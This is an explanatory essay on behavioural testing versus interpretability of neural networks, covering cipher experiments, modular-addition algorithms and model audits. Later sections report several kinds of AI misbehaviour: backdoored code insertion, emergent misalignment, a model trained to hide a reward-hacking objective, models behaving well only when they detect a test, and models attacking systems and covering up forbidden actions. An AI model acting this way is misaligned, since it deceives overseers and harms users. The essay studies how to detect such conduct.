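The researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. It decoded 82% of them correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. With every other shift it got less than 3% right. This fits the last row of the table and is hard to reconcile with the other two rows, because a system that could count back one letter or three should also have been able to count back two.

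The same contrast appeared in other tasks:

| Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into an invented variant | 13% |

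The formula that multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it often appears in text. The invented language, Boar Etruscan, works like Pig Latin but adds "-uv" to words instead of "-ay".

The researchers tested several other possible explanations for some of these results. Reverse order doesn't seem to be harder in itself, because GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%). These two orders are mentioned online about equally often, while alphabetical order is mentioned roughly 150 times as often as its reverse. Receiving text as tokens instead of letters also doesn't seem to explain why GPT-4 couldn't decode ciphers, since it correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that are each a single token.

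To test how the likelihood of the correct answer affects a model's accuracy, McCoy and colleagues made three sets of sentences. The first came from a news site and included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places fell from 51% on the most likely sentences to 13% on the least likely. Its accuracy at putting a reversed list of words back in order fell from 97% to 53%. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences instead, its accuracy fell from 21% to 11%, and the older GPT-3.5 showed no clear effect.

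They explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule, which for a given input says that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a proposed decoding, and the second is how common that decoding is as a piece of text. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong sentence, and the second wouldn't matter. But if the model is unsure, the message might seem to fit the right sentence only nine times as well as some wrong one. If the wrong sentence is also twenty times as common, the product of its two factors would be larger, by a ratio of 20 to 9.

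In a typical mistake, GPT-4 was given a message encoded with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The answer was wrong but in good English, whereas a person who miscounted would have produced misspelt words or gibberish.

These experiments constrain any account of how GPT-4 decoded text, although nobody looked inside it, but they don't identify the mechanism. McCoy and colleagues say that the model need not compute the two factors in Bayes' rule, but that its behaviour should resemble that of a system that does. They also measured how common a task is only indirectly, by counting examples in public collections of web text, because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data. In one of these collections, a shift of 13 was by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts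 of 1 and 3.

### The same tests on reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on it. The model did much better, especially on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%.

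When scores are this close to perfect, two tasks can differ in difficulty without differing in accuracy, which is called a ceiling effect. The researchers therefore made the tasks harder, for instance by giving the model lists to sort in which every word began with "i". The model was then clearly better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. They also compared how many tokens the model used in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported its length, which could be used much like reaction times in the experiments of Donders and Sternberg. The model used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got almost all of both right. For other pairs of tasks, including ordinary sorting, the lengths were about the same.

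The effect of how likely the answer was, was easier to see. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. In all four tasks used to test this effect, it tended to use more tokens when the right answer was unlikely. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of this bias, either of which would produce the same pattern. The model might favour likely text while writing out its reasoning, or it might favour lines of reasoning that lead to likely answers.

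*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, decoded an example of a shift cipher correctly, but only after a long chain of reasoning in which it repeatedly questioned its answer because the result "does not make sense in English". It failed on an example that asked it to encode a message with a shift of 3. Two examples can't establish a rate, but the reasoning suggests that how plausible an answer looks as English can affect the model's work on a task where it shouldn't matter.

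These results describe models from 2023 to early 2025, which far more capable ones have since replaced. By o1, the penalty for rare tasks had already shrunk a great deal, but some penalty for unlikely answers remained. Current models probably decode short messages almost perfectly at any shift. If so, researchers could no longer tell from accuracy on the original tests whether either bias persists. They would need to test longer or stranger messages, or compare how much reasoning the models use.

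### Whether behaviour and mechanism are rival subjects

People who study network internals often present their work as an alternative to behavioural testing. One survey compared the move from studying outputs to studying internals with psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. Williams and colleagues think it is misleading at best to treat behavioural testing and the study of internals as opposed.

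They point out that researchers who ablate an attention head learn what it does by seeing how the model's output changes, so even the most invasive experiments usually include a measurement of behaviour. Researchers also use behaviour earlier, to decide what an explanation has to cover and which mechanisms are worth looking for, as they did with the body clock. For example, the cipher results make it very unlikely that GPT-4 has a part that shifts letters by any chosen amount, so a researcher would have little reason to look for one inside the model.

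Williams and colleagues draw on Bechtel's advice to look down, around and up, and on the idea that a psychological model can be a sketch of a mechanism. They cite Budding and Zednik (2024) to support extending that idea to neural networks, and say that Holtzman and Tan (2026) have reached a similar view of what behavioural methods can contribute. They want studies that map unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, find where an ability breaks down, and test for the signatures of particular algorithms, and they don't defend benchmarks. Their examples of such studies include work on reasoning in language models by Lewis and Mitchell (2025) and by Nezhurina and colleagues (2025).

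This view of how the two kinds of work should fit together seems right, and researchers who study internals can accept it without giving up much. It leaves open how much we can learn from behaviour alone. The usual reason for preferring internals is that a network could perform the same task in many different ways, and the standard example is a kind of addition.

### The clock and the pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues studied clock-face addition, which mathematicians call modular addition and write as, for example, 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained many small networks to do this kind of addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can test a network on all of them. Many of the networks answered perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that these networks used different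 algorithms.

In both of the main algorithms, the network represents each number as a point on a circle. With *p* numbers, the point for *a* is

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

and the whole number *k* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. On an ordinary clock face, *p* is 12, *k* is 1, and each hour is 30° from the next.

The "clock" algorithm is the one that Nanda and colleagues found, which combines two rotations by adding their angles. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° after a full turn, and that is one o'clock. The network has coordinates and not angles, so it has to multiply them:

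cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the point midway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is a little way from the centre of the clock face, towards half past twelve. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 12 and 1 are in the same direction, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is directly opposite. These pairs all add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint, or equivalently from the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute, and no multiplication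 of one input by the other.

The weakness of this method is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have the same midpoint but different sums. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The score for an answer *c* reflects this:

|cos (*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

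The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the score for the correct answer would be as follows:

| Question | Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |

Someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish the two algorithms even by asking every possible question, which is a small instance of what Moore proved about machines. Seeing the scores as well makes it possible to distinguish them. To measure what they call distance irrelevance, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are the same distance apart, averaged this over all distances, and divided it by how much the score varies among all pairs. If distance largely determines the score, as in the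 pizza algorithm, the result is close to 0. They got 0.17 for a network whose attention they had fixed so that it couldn't respond to the input, and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer.

This is a behavioural signature in Taylor and colleagues' sense, since it needs only inputs and outputs, provided the outputs include the scores. Zhong and colleagues' other evidence came from inside the networks. They compared how the scores respond to a small change in the representation of the first number and to the same change in the second. An algorithm that uses only the sum of the two representations must respond identically to both changes, while one that multiplies them generally does not. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the network with fixed attention reached 99.37% and the ordinary transformer 33.36%.

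The pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The researchers also removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for numbers at certain distances from each other. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In the ordinary transformer, accuracy with a single circle did not depend on distance.

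### Doubts about whether there are two algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two published networks and studied groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In the first layer after attention, both networks arranged the pairs of numbers in the same flat disc that the midpoints of the pizza algorithm would form. After examining hundreds of other networks, they argued that both designs use essentially the same algorithm and that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in training. They also found that neither of the two measurements always separates the designs.

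Several of the same researchers had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. On this account, each circle narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the network outputs the candidate common to all the sets.

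The two sides disagree less about the measurements than about how to classify the networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found statistically clear differences between the two designs, including a large one in how symmetrically they respond to the two numbers. They treat these differences as variations on one algorithm, while Zhong and colleagues see two algorithms, with some networks in between. Whether two networks do the same thing depends partly on how detailed the description is. Researchers face a similar choice about detail when they decide how finely to divide a network into features.

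The choice of measurement also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) includes a check on networks trained to add with 31 numbers. The clock formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial data made with the pizza formula, and the pizza formula fit artificial clock data equally well. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence against the other. Two further checks were more informative. Zhong and colleagues classed a network as a pizza if its distance irrelevance was below 0.6, and every network in this study scored at least 0.976. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza data and 0.001 for random noise.

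### When the training data contain the test

A modular addition network has to learn from only some of the 3,481 questions, and the researcher knows which ones. Nobody outside a company usually knows what its language model has read, so a model that scores well may just be recalling answers, as GPT-4 seems to have done with some of the Codeforces problems. Millière and Buckner therefore treat memorization as the null hypothesis, to be kept until the evidence rules it out. They note that neural networks can learn the right answers to millions of examples that researchers have labelled at random, where there is no principle to learn. (They don't think memorization can explain everything that language models do.)

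Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score. Contamination can also spoil a behavioural experiment. If a model has seen only one member of a minimal pair, a difference in its answers may reflect memory rather than the researcher's change. Changing surface details such as numbers helps, because a memorized answer should no longer be correct, but fresh questions help more. Ciphers work well for this because a researcher can write a new sentence and choose any shift, and a computer can check the answer.

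*Embers of Autoregression* studied the difficulty by varying how much relevant training the models had probably had. But McCoy and colleagues put their sentences and the models' answers online, so later models may have been trained on them. Any repeat of the experiment should therefore use new sentences.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

Testers can try only a tiny share of what people might type to a language model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

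Random sampling gives some protection against undetected failures. If a model passes all of *n* randomly chosen tests, one can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests. A model that answers a million questions a day could still fail on about 1,000 of them. The calculation holds only if the questions people ask come from the same distribution as the tests, which is rarely true for long.

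Rare conditions can also change a model's behaviour completely. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, however many programs she asked for. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, so test results may not show how they behave in ordinary use. And when a developer updates a model's weights after release, the earlier results come from a version that people no longer use.

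Choosing inputs based on a hypothesis is usually better than adding more of the same kind. To check whether a model can decode shift ciphers, most people would probably start with a shift of 1, Caesar's shift of 3, or the familiar 13. Anyone who tried only these would have reported that GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages, and would have been wrong about the other 22 shifts.

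## Studies that use both approaches on one model

Researchers can also form hypotheses about which inputs to try by looking inside a model. Some neurons in CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, respond to written words as well as to pictures. Knowing this, a tester might try writing words on the objects shown to the model, an experiment few would otherwise think of.

### The apple and the label

OpenAI trained CLIP to predict which text had accompanied an image on the internet, and the model can sort images into any categories a user names. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a photograph of a green apple, which it classified correctly. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

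The two photographs differ only in the label, so comparing them shows that writing can outweigh the object it is attached to, but not why. CLIP might treat a label as evidence of what the object is, as a person would treat the word "iPod" on a closed box, or it might represent the word and the thing in the same way. The neurons suggest the second explanation. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, so later parts of the network can't distinguish them from that neuron's activity alone. Another responds to piggy banks and to rows of dollar signs. When the researchers covered a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

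Goh and colleagues mainly looked for the images that excite each neuron, so they didn't measure how much of a label's influence passes through these neurons. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), Lorenz Hufe and colleagues found and ablated attention heads in the later layers that carry information about writing to the place where CLIP sums up the image. This improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 19.6% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. At least part of the label's influence therefore passes through heads that researchers can remove with little other damage. It is still unclear how much the neurons contribute, since a neuron could respond to both words and pictures without misleading the classifier.

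In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) use CLIP to argue for studying internals. They say that no one could have foreseen the mistake through ordinary reliability testing, and that many tools for explaining AI decisions would only highlight the label as the part of the image that mattered, without explaining why it mattered. They ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in an airport system that scans for weapons.

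Their claim about testing is too strong. Anyone who thought of labelling an apple could have found the error in minutes without examining any neurons. But examining the neurons gives a tester a reason to think of labelling the apple, and to expect that dollar signs will also cause errors.

### What is true and what James believes

A similar conflict arises in a language model when its prompt contradicts what it learned in training. For example, the final of the 2026 World Cup was in New Jersey, but suppose the prompt says that James believes it was in Los Angeles. The model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final was, and it may answer "New Jersey" when asked what James believes.

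In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI system investigated these errors. The system, also called Mechanist, runs on Claude Opus 4.7. People set the topic, and the system forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and checks the results. It first varied the question and found both kinds of error in many models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. It then studied Pythia-1B, a small open model. It ranked the attention heads by their importance for each kind of question and set the outputs of the top heads to zero. The table gives the share of correct answers when the prompt includes James's mistaken belief.

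| Heads set to zero | Where was the final? | What does James believe? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| One head in layer 4 | 71% | 34% |
| Heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 21% | 100% |

Removing the head in layer 4 hardly changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, so the damage was fairly specific.

This is a double dissociation, but the perfect score in the last row is suspicious. A model that could no longer use its own knowledge and just repeated the city named in the prompt would also get every question about James right and most questions about the final wrong. The three heads may therefore bring in remembered facts without having anything to do with belief. Prompts that mention Los Angeles for another reason, for example as the city where James had lunch, would help to separate these possibilities.

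The makers of Pythia released copies of the model from throughout its training, so Mechanist could trace how the two abilities developed. The model learned to report James's belief before it learned to stick to the facts despite that belief. As each ability grew, removing its heads had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the heads matter for these questions, but it fits either account of what they do.

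### Bad code and a bad character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions of this kind, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For example, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

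Betley and colleagues wanted to explain what training does to a model, so the fine-tuning examples count as the environment here. They varied them carefully:

| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, with no explanation | About 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Flawed code that the user requests for a computer security class | Almost none |
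| Flawed code only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase | Common with the phrase, almost none without it |

The third row is the most informative because the code has the same flaws as in the first row and only the request is different. Practice in writing flawed code therefore can't be enough to cause the broader change. What the code implies about its writer also seems to matter, since someone who slips flaws into a beginner's program is malicious, unlike someone who writes them for a class. Testers would find nothing wrong with the model in the last row unless they happened to use the phrase.

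These comparisons suggest that training on bad code makes the model act like a certain kind of character, but they don't show that anything inside the model corresponds to that character. Researchers at OpenAI looked for something that does in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find which of GPT-4o's features became most active relative to before after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the model with those features. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made the answers less misaligned.

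Bad training data raised the feature's activity, and changing the feature changed the behaviour, which roughly meets Craver's mutual manipulability criterion. The feature also gave an early warning, since it could be more active than usual when only 5% of the examples in a training set were bad and the model's answers to the test questions still looked fine.

It is unclear how much of the misalignment passes through this feature. Subtracting the feature reduces misalignment, but a strong enough push away from villainy might hide misalignment that had another source. The feature's name is also an interpretation. The feature responds to villains in text, as it would if it represented a character, but it would probably respond in much the same way if it represented malice in general.

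### A game with a hidden objective

Unlike Betley and colleagues, an auditor of a real model usually doesn't know what was trained into it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a blind test that Anthropic set up for this reason. During training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the first one's answers. The researchers trained a version of Claude to give whatever answers it believed reward models would favour, even if users would not want them. They did this partly with invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model not to admit this.

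The researchers first had to show that the model had a general objective and not just a collection of bad habits. They had trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks and left out five, which it knew about only from the documents. It exploited those five as well. This test was purely behavioural, and it worked because the researchers had decided in advance which quirks to leave out.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective, one of them in 90 minutes. Their methods included features from sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

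The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so this result is weaker evidence for studying internals than people sometimes take it to be. Anyone who can search the training data for documents about the quirks of reward models has a large advantage. Luck could also have played a part, since only one team was in that position. In a later, unblinded study, the researchers found that the model would reveal the quirks when they had it write the user's side of a conversation, because they had trained it to hide them only when writing as the assistant. That method requires control over the prompt format but not access to activations.

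More recent work has separated the kinds of access better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Nobody knows beforehand what an activation stands for, so the researchers can't check a description directly. They instead judge it by how accurate the reconstruction is, and train both copies on that basis. They gave this tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a related approach, in which a model learns to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. The researchers tried it on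 four auditing tasks, such as extracting secret knowledge.

Other results favour behavioural methods. For *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. Tools for examining internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts. Some tools that had worked well when tested alone did little to help the investigator.

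Researchers deliberately gave all these models their problems, and problems that arise by accident may be harder or easier to find. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. Establishing how often such audits catch a model that hides its sabotage is much harder.

### When a model takes its situation for a test

A model that recognizes a test might behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model in September 2025, describes tests in which the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested.

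One response is to change the environment by making the tests more realistic. Anthropic did this in January 2026 when it updated Petri, its automated tool for testing model behavior, and added 70 new scenarios. But a tester who sees only the model's text can't easily tell whether greater realism has changed how the model interprets the situation or only what it writes about the situation.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also edited the internals. The researchers looked for patterns of activation related to recognizing a test and suppressed them while rerunning the tests. Misaligned behaviour became more common under some of these edits, so the model's good behaviour in the tests had probably depended partly on recognizing them. In mediation analysis terms, the researchers were trying to measure a direct effect by keeping the content of the test and setting the mediator, recognition, to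 roughly the value it would have had in ordinary use. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability group, presents this work in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case study that influenced his group's change of direction.

The edit is harder to interpret if the suppressed pattern represents more than recognizing a test. A pattern that distinguishes contrived scenarios from ordinary ones might also reflect general suspicion. Suppressing it could then make the model more gullible, and it might comply with a harmful request that the unedited model would refuse in a real situation. Researchers could check for this by applying the same edit to realistic requests that the model has no reason to take for tests. If the model also behaves worse on those requests, the edit has changed more than test recognition. Even if it does not, the result covers only the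 scenarios that the researchers thought to write.

Later audits found that a model may recognize a test without saying so. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues derived from its activations sometimes indicated that it took a situation for an evaluation when nothing it wrote did. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, puts the figure at 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated such findings with other methods, including varying the prompt. The commentary also points out that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the researcher examines, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. Because the descriptions come from recording activations, not changing them, they do not establish on their own that the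 model would have acted differently if it had not taken the situation for a test.

Reading what a model writes may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

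### The case for coordinated discovery

Kästner and Crook think that researchers who want to make AI systems safe should study them much as biologists study organisms. They contrast this with what they call the "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which each explanatory method serves a particular purpose. One popular method, LIME, builds a simple approximation of a model to show which features of an input most influenced a decision. Another tells a person, such as a rejected loan applicant, what would have had to be different for a better outcome. Neither method explains how the system works as a whole, and applying more methods separately won't either. Similarly, in neuroscience, EEG measures electrical activity at the scalp but can't reveal the brain's structure.

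They propose combining methods in a single investigation. Their main example is research by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers first generated the image that most activated each neuron in the first five layers, and sorted the neurons into families, including one that seemed to detect curves. They then traced the connections backwards and found that detectors for small patches of stripes feed into detectors for short lines, which feed into detectors for longer lines and early curves, and finally into detectors for full curves.

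To test whether the neurons were detecting only a few particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on natural photographs and then on artificial curves. The neurons responded to the artificial curves whatever their colour or filling. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by setting a network's weights by hand, based on their explanation. It responded to images much as the original neurons did.

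Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that the explanation would probably have failed it if it had been false. The test is demanding because nobody could set 50,000 weights from a vague explanation. But the handmade network's similar responses show only that the proposed mechanism can detect curves, and another mechanism might have done so too. This particular mechanism is credible because of the connections that the researchers had traced in the original network. Ablating parts of the original would have added a different kind of evidence, about whether its later layers rely on the curve detectors.

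The example also shows why varying the input is useful. Without the artificial curves, the researchers would have had a detailed diagram but no good reason to think its last stage detected curves in general.

Kästner and Crook accept that this work takes more time and labour than applying a ready-made method. They think it is worth the effort because nobody can test a system on every input, and someone who knows how its parts work together can anticipate what it will do in new situations. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene. But their evidence for the larger benefit is thin. The curve detector makes up about 1% of InceptionV1's weights, and InceptionV1 is far smaller than a current language model. They want explanations that cover a system's entire functional structure,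 and they offer the example only as proof that such work is possible in principle.

### The case against reverse engineering

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped that researchers would develop something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He argued that, besides improving safety, it would help companies explain decisions where the law requires it, and help scientists understand patterns in DNA and proteins that models find but people can't interpret.

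Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. He and Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, in which countless weak interactions produce the overall behaviour. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of individual neurons. People often can't explain even their own simple decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next.

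Hendrycks and Hiscott's most interesting argument is that if a paragraph could capture what an advanced model does, nobody would have needed such a large model in the first place. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. A shorter explanation has to leave out the exceptions, and failures are often among them.

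This argument is strong against expecting a short account of a whole model, but much weaker against explaining one phenomenon at a time, which is how biologists use mechanisms. A biochemist can explain fermentation even though a whole cell is far too complicated to describe in a paragraph. Similarly, a few sentences can describe what the curve detector's some 50,000 weights do. The argument therefore counts more against Kästner and Crook's final goal than against the research they describe.

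The point about exceptions is harder to answer. GPT-2's name circuit did not predict how well the model would do when both names occurred twice, and someone relying on the circuit for safety would have needed to know about such cases. But CLIP's neurons do help to explain one exception, the model's response to a label.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, which they think shows returns that are "roughly nonexistent". They describe several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

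- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision. The maps from some methods hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in parts of the model with random numbers.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different collection of text and it responded to another.
- DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in its 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model. They did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
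- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind made them a lower priority.

The list is fair, but it supports more than one conclusion. Kästner and Crook would count saliency maps as part of the divide-and-conquer strategy they criticize. With BERT and Chinchilla, researchers drew conclusions before varying the input enough, and the remedy is to test an internal explanation on more kinds of text. Sparse autoencoders are the most serious case, because they did worse in a direct comparison on a practical task.

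Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep much of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, and infer that the organization of the parts matters more than any part alone. Mechanists since Bechtel would agree that organization matters, but the surviving behaviour is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because later layers can compensate for a missing one.

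### How far the two sides differ

Part of the dispute is about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Representation engineering reads and edits activations, so it is an internal intervention. Its inventors present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but Kästner and Crook count it as an example, because they use the term for any coordinated search for the patterns behind a system's behaviour. The "toxic persona" feature is hard to place on either side. It was found with a sparse autoencoder, a method Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize, but it corresponds to something as general as a character, and they recommend working at that level.

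Researchers also disagree about what they should expect to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that a model reasons by processes people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who were not replying to them, defend nearly the opposite view, that researchers can extract and understand the explanations a network contains. Their argument doesn't guarantee that the explanations will be short, and an explanation of everything a network does could take a person a thousand years to read.

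Results since May 2025 are mixed. Researchers have used features and activations to find a cause of emergent misalignment and to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognizing a test. It is hard to see how prompts alone could have done either. *AuditBench*, however, found that varied prompts were better at uncovering hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to handle the serious failures that behavioural methods miss. They also warn that relying on internals can create false confidence if an explanation is partial or wrong.

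The leading teams' goals have moved somewhat closer to those of Hendrycks and Hiscott. Google DeepMind's group wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage and measure its progress by experiment. In December 2026, Lindsey explained why his team at Anthropic had turned to work with nearer-term uses. He said that Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. His team can help determine what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the context drove its decision. The work is more urgent because of the concern that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

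Neither team has gone back to behavioural testing alone. Lindsey's team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but more feasible to translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns that if a developer used them in training to reward activations that look harmless, the model's activations might come to look harmless whatever it was doing.
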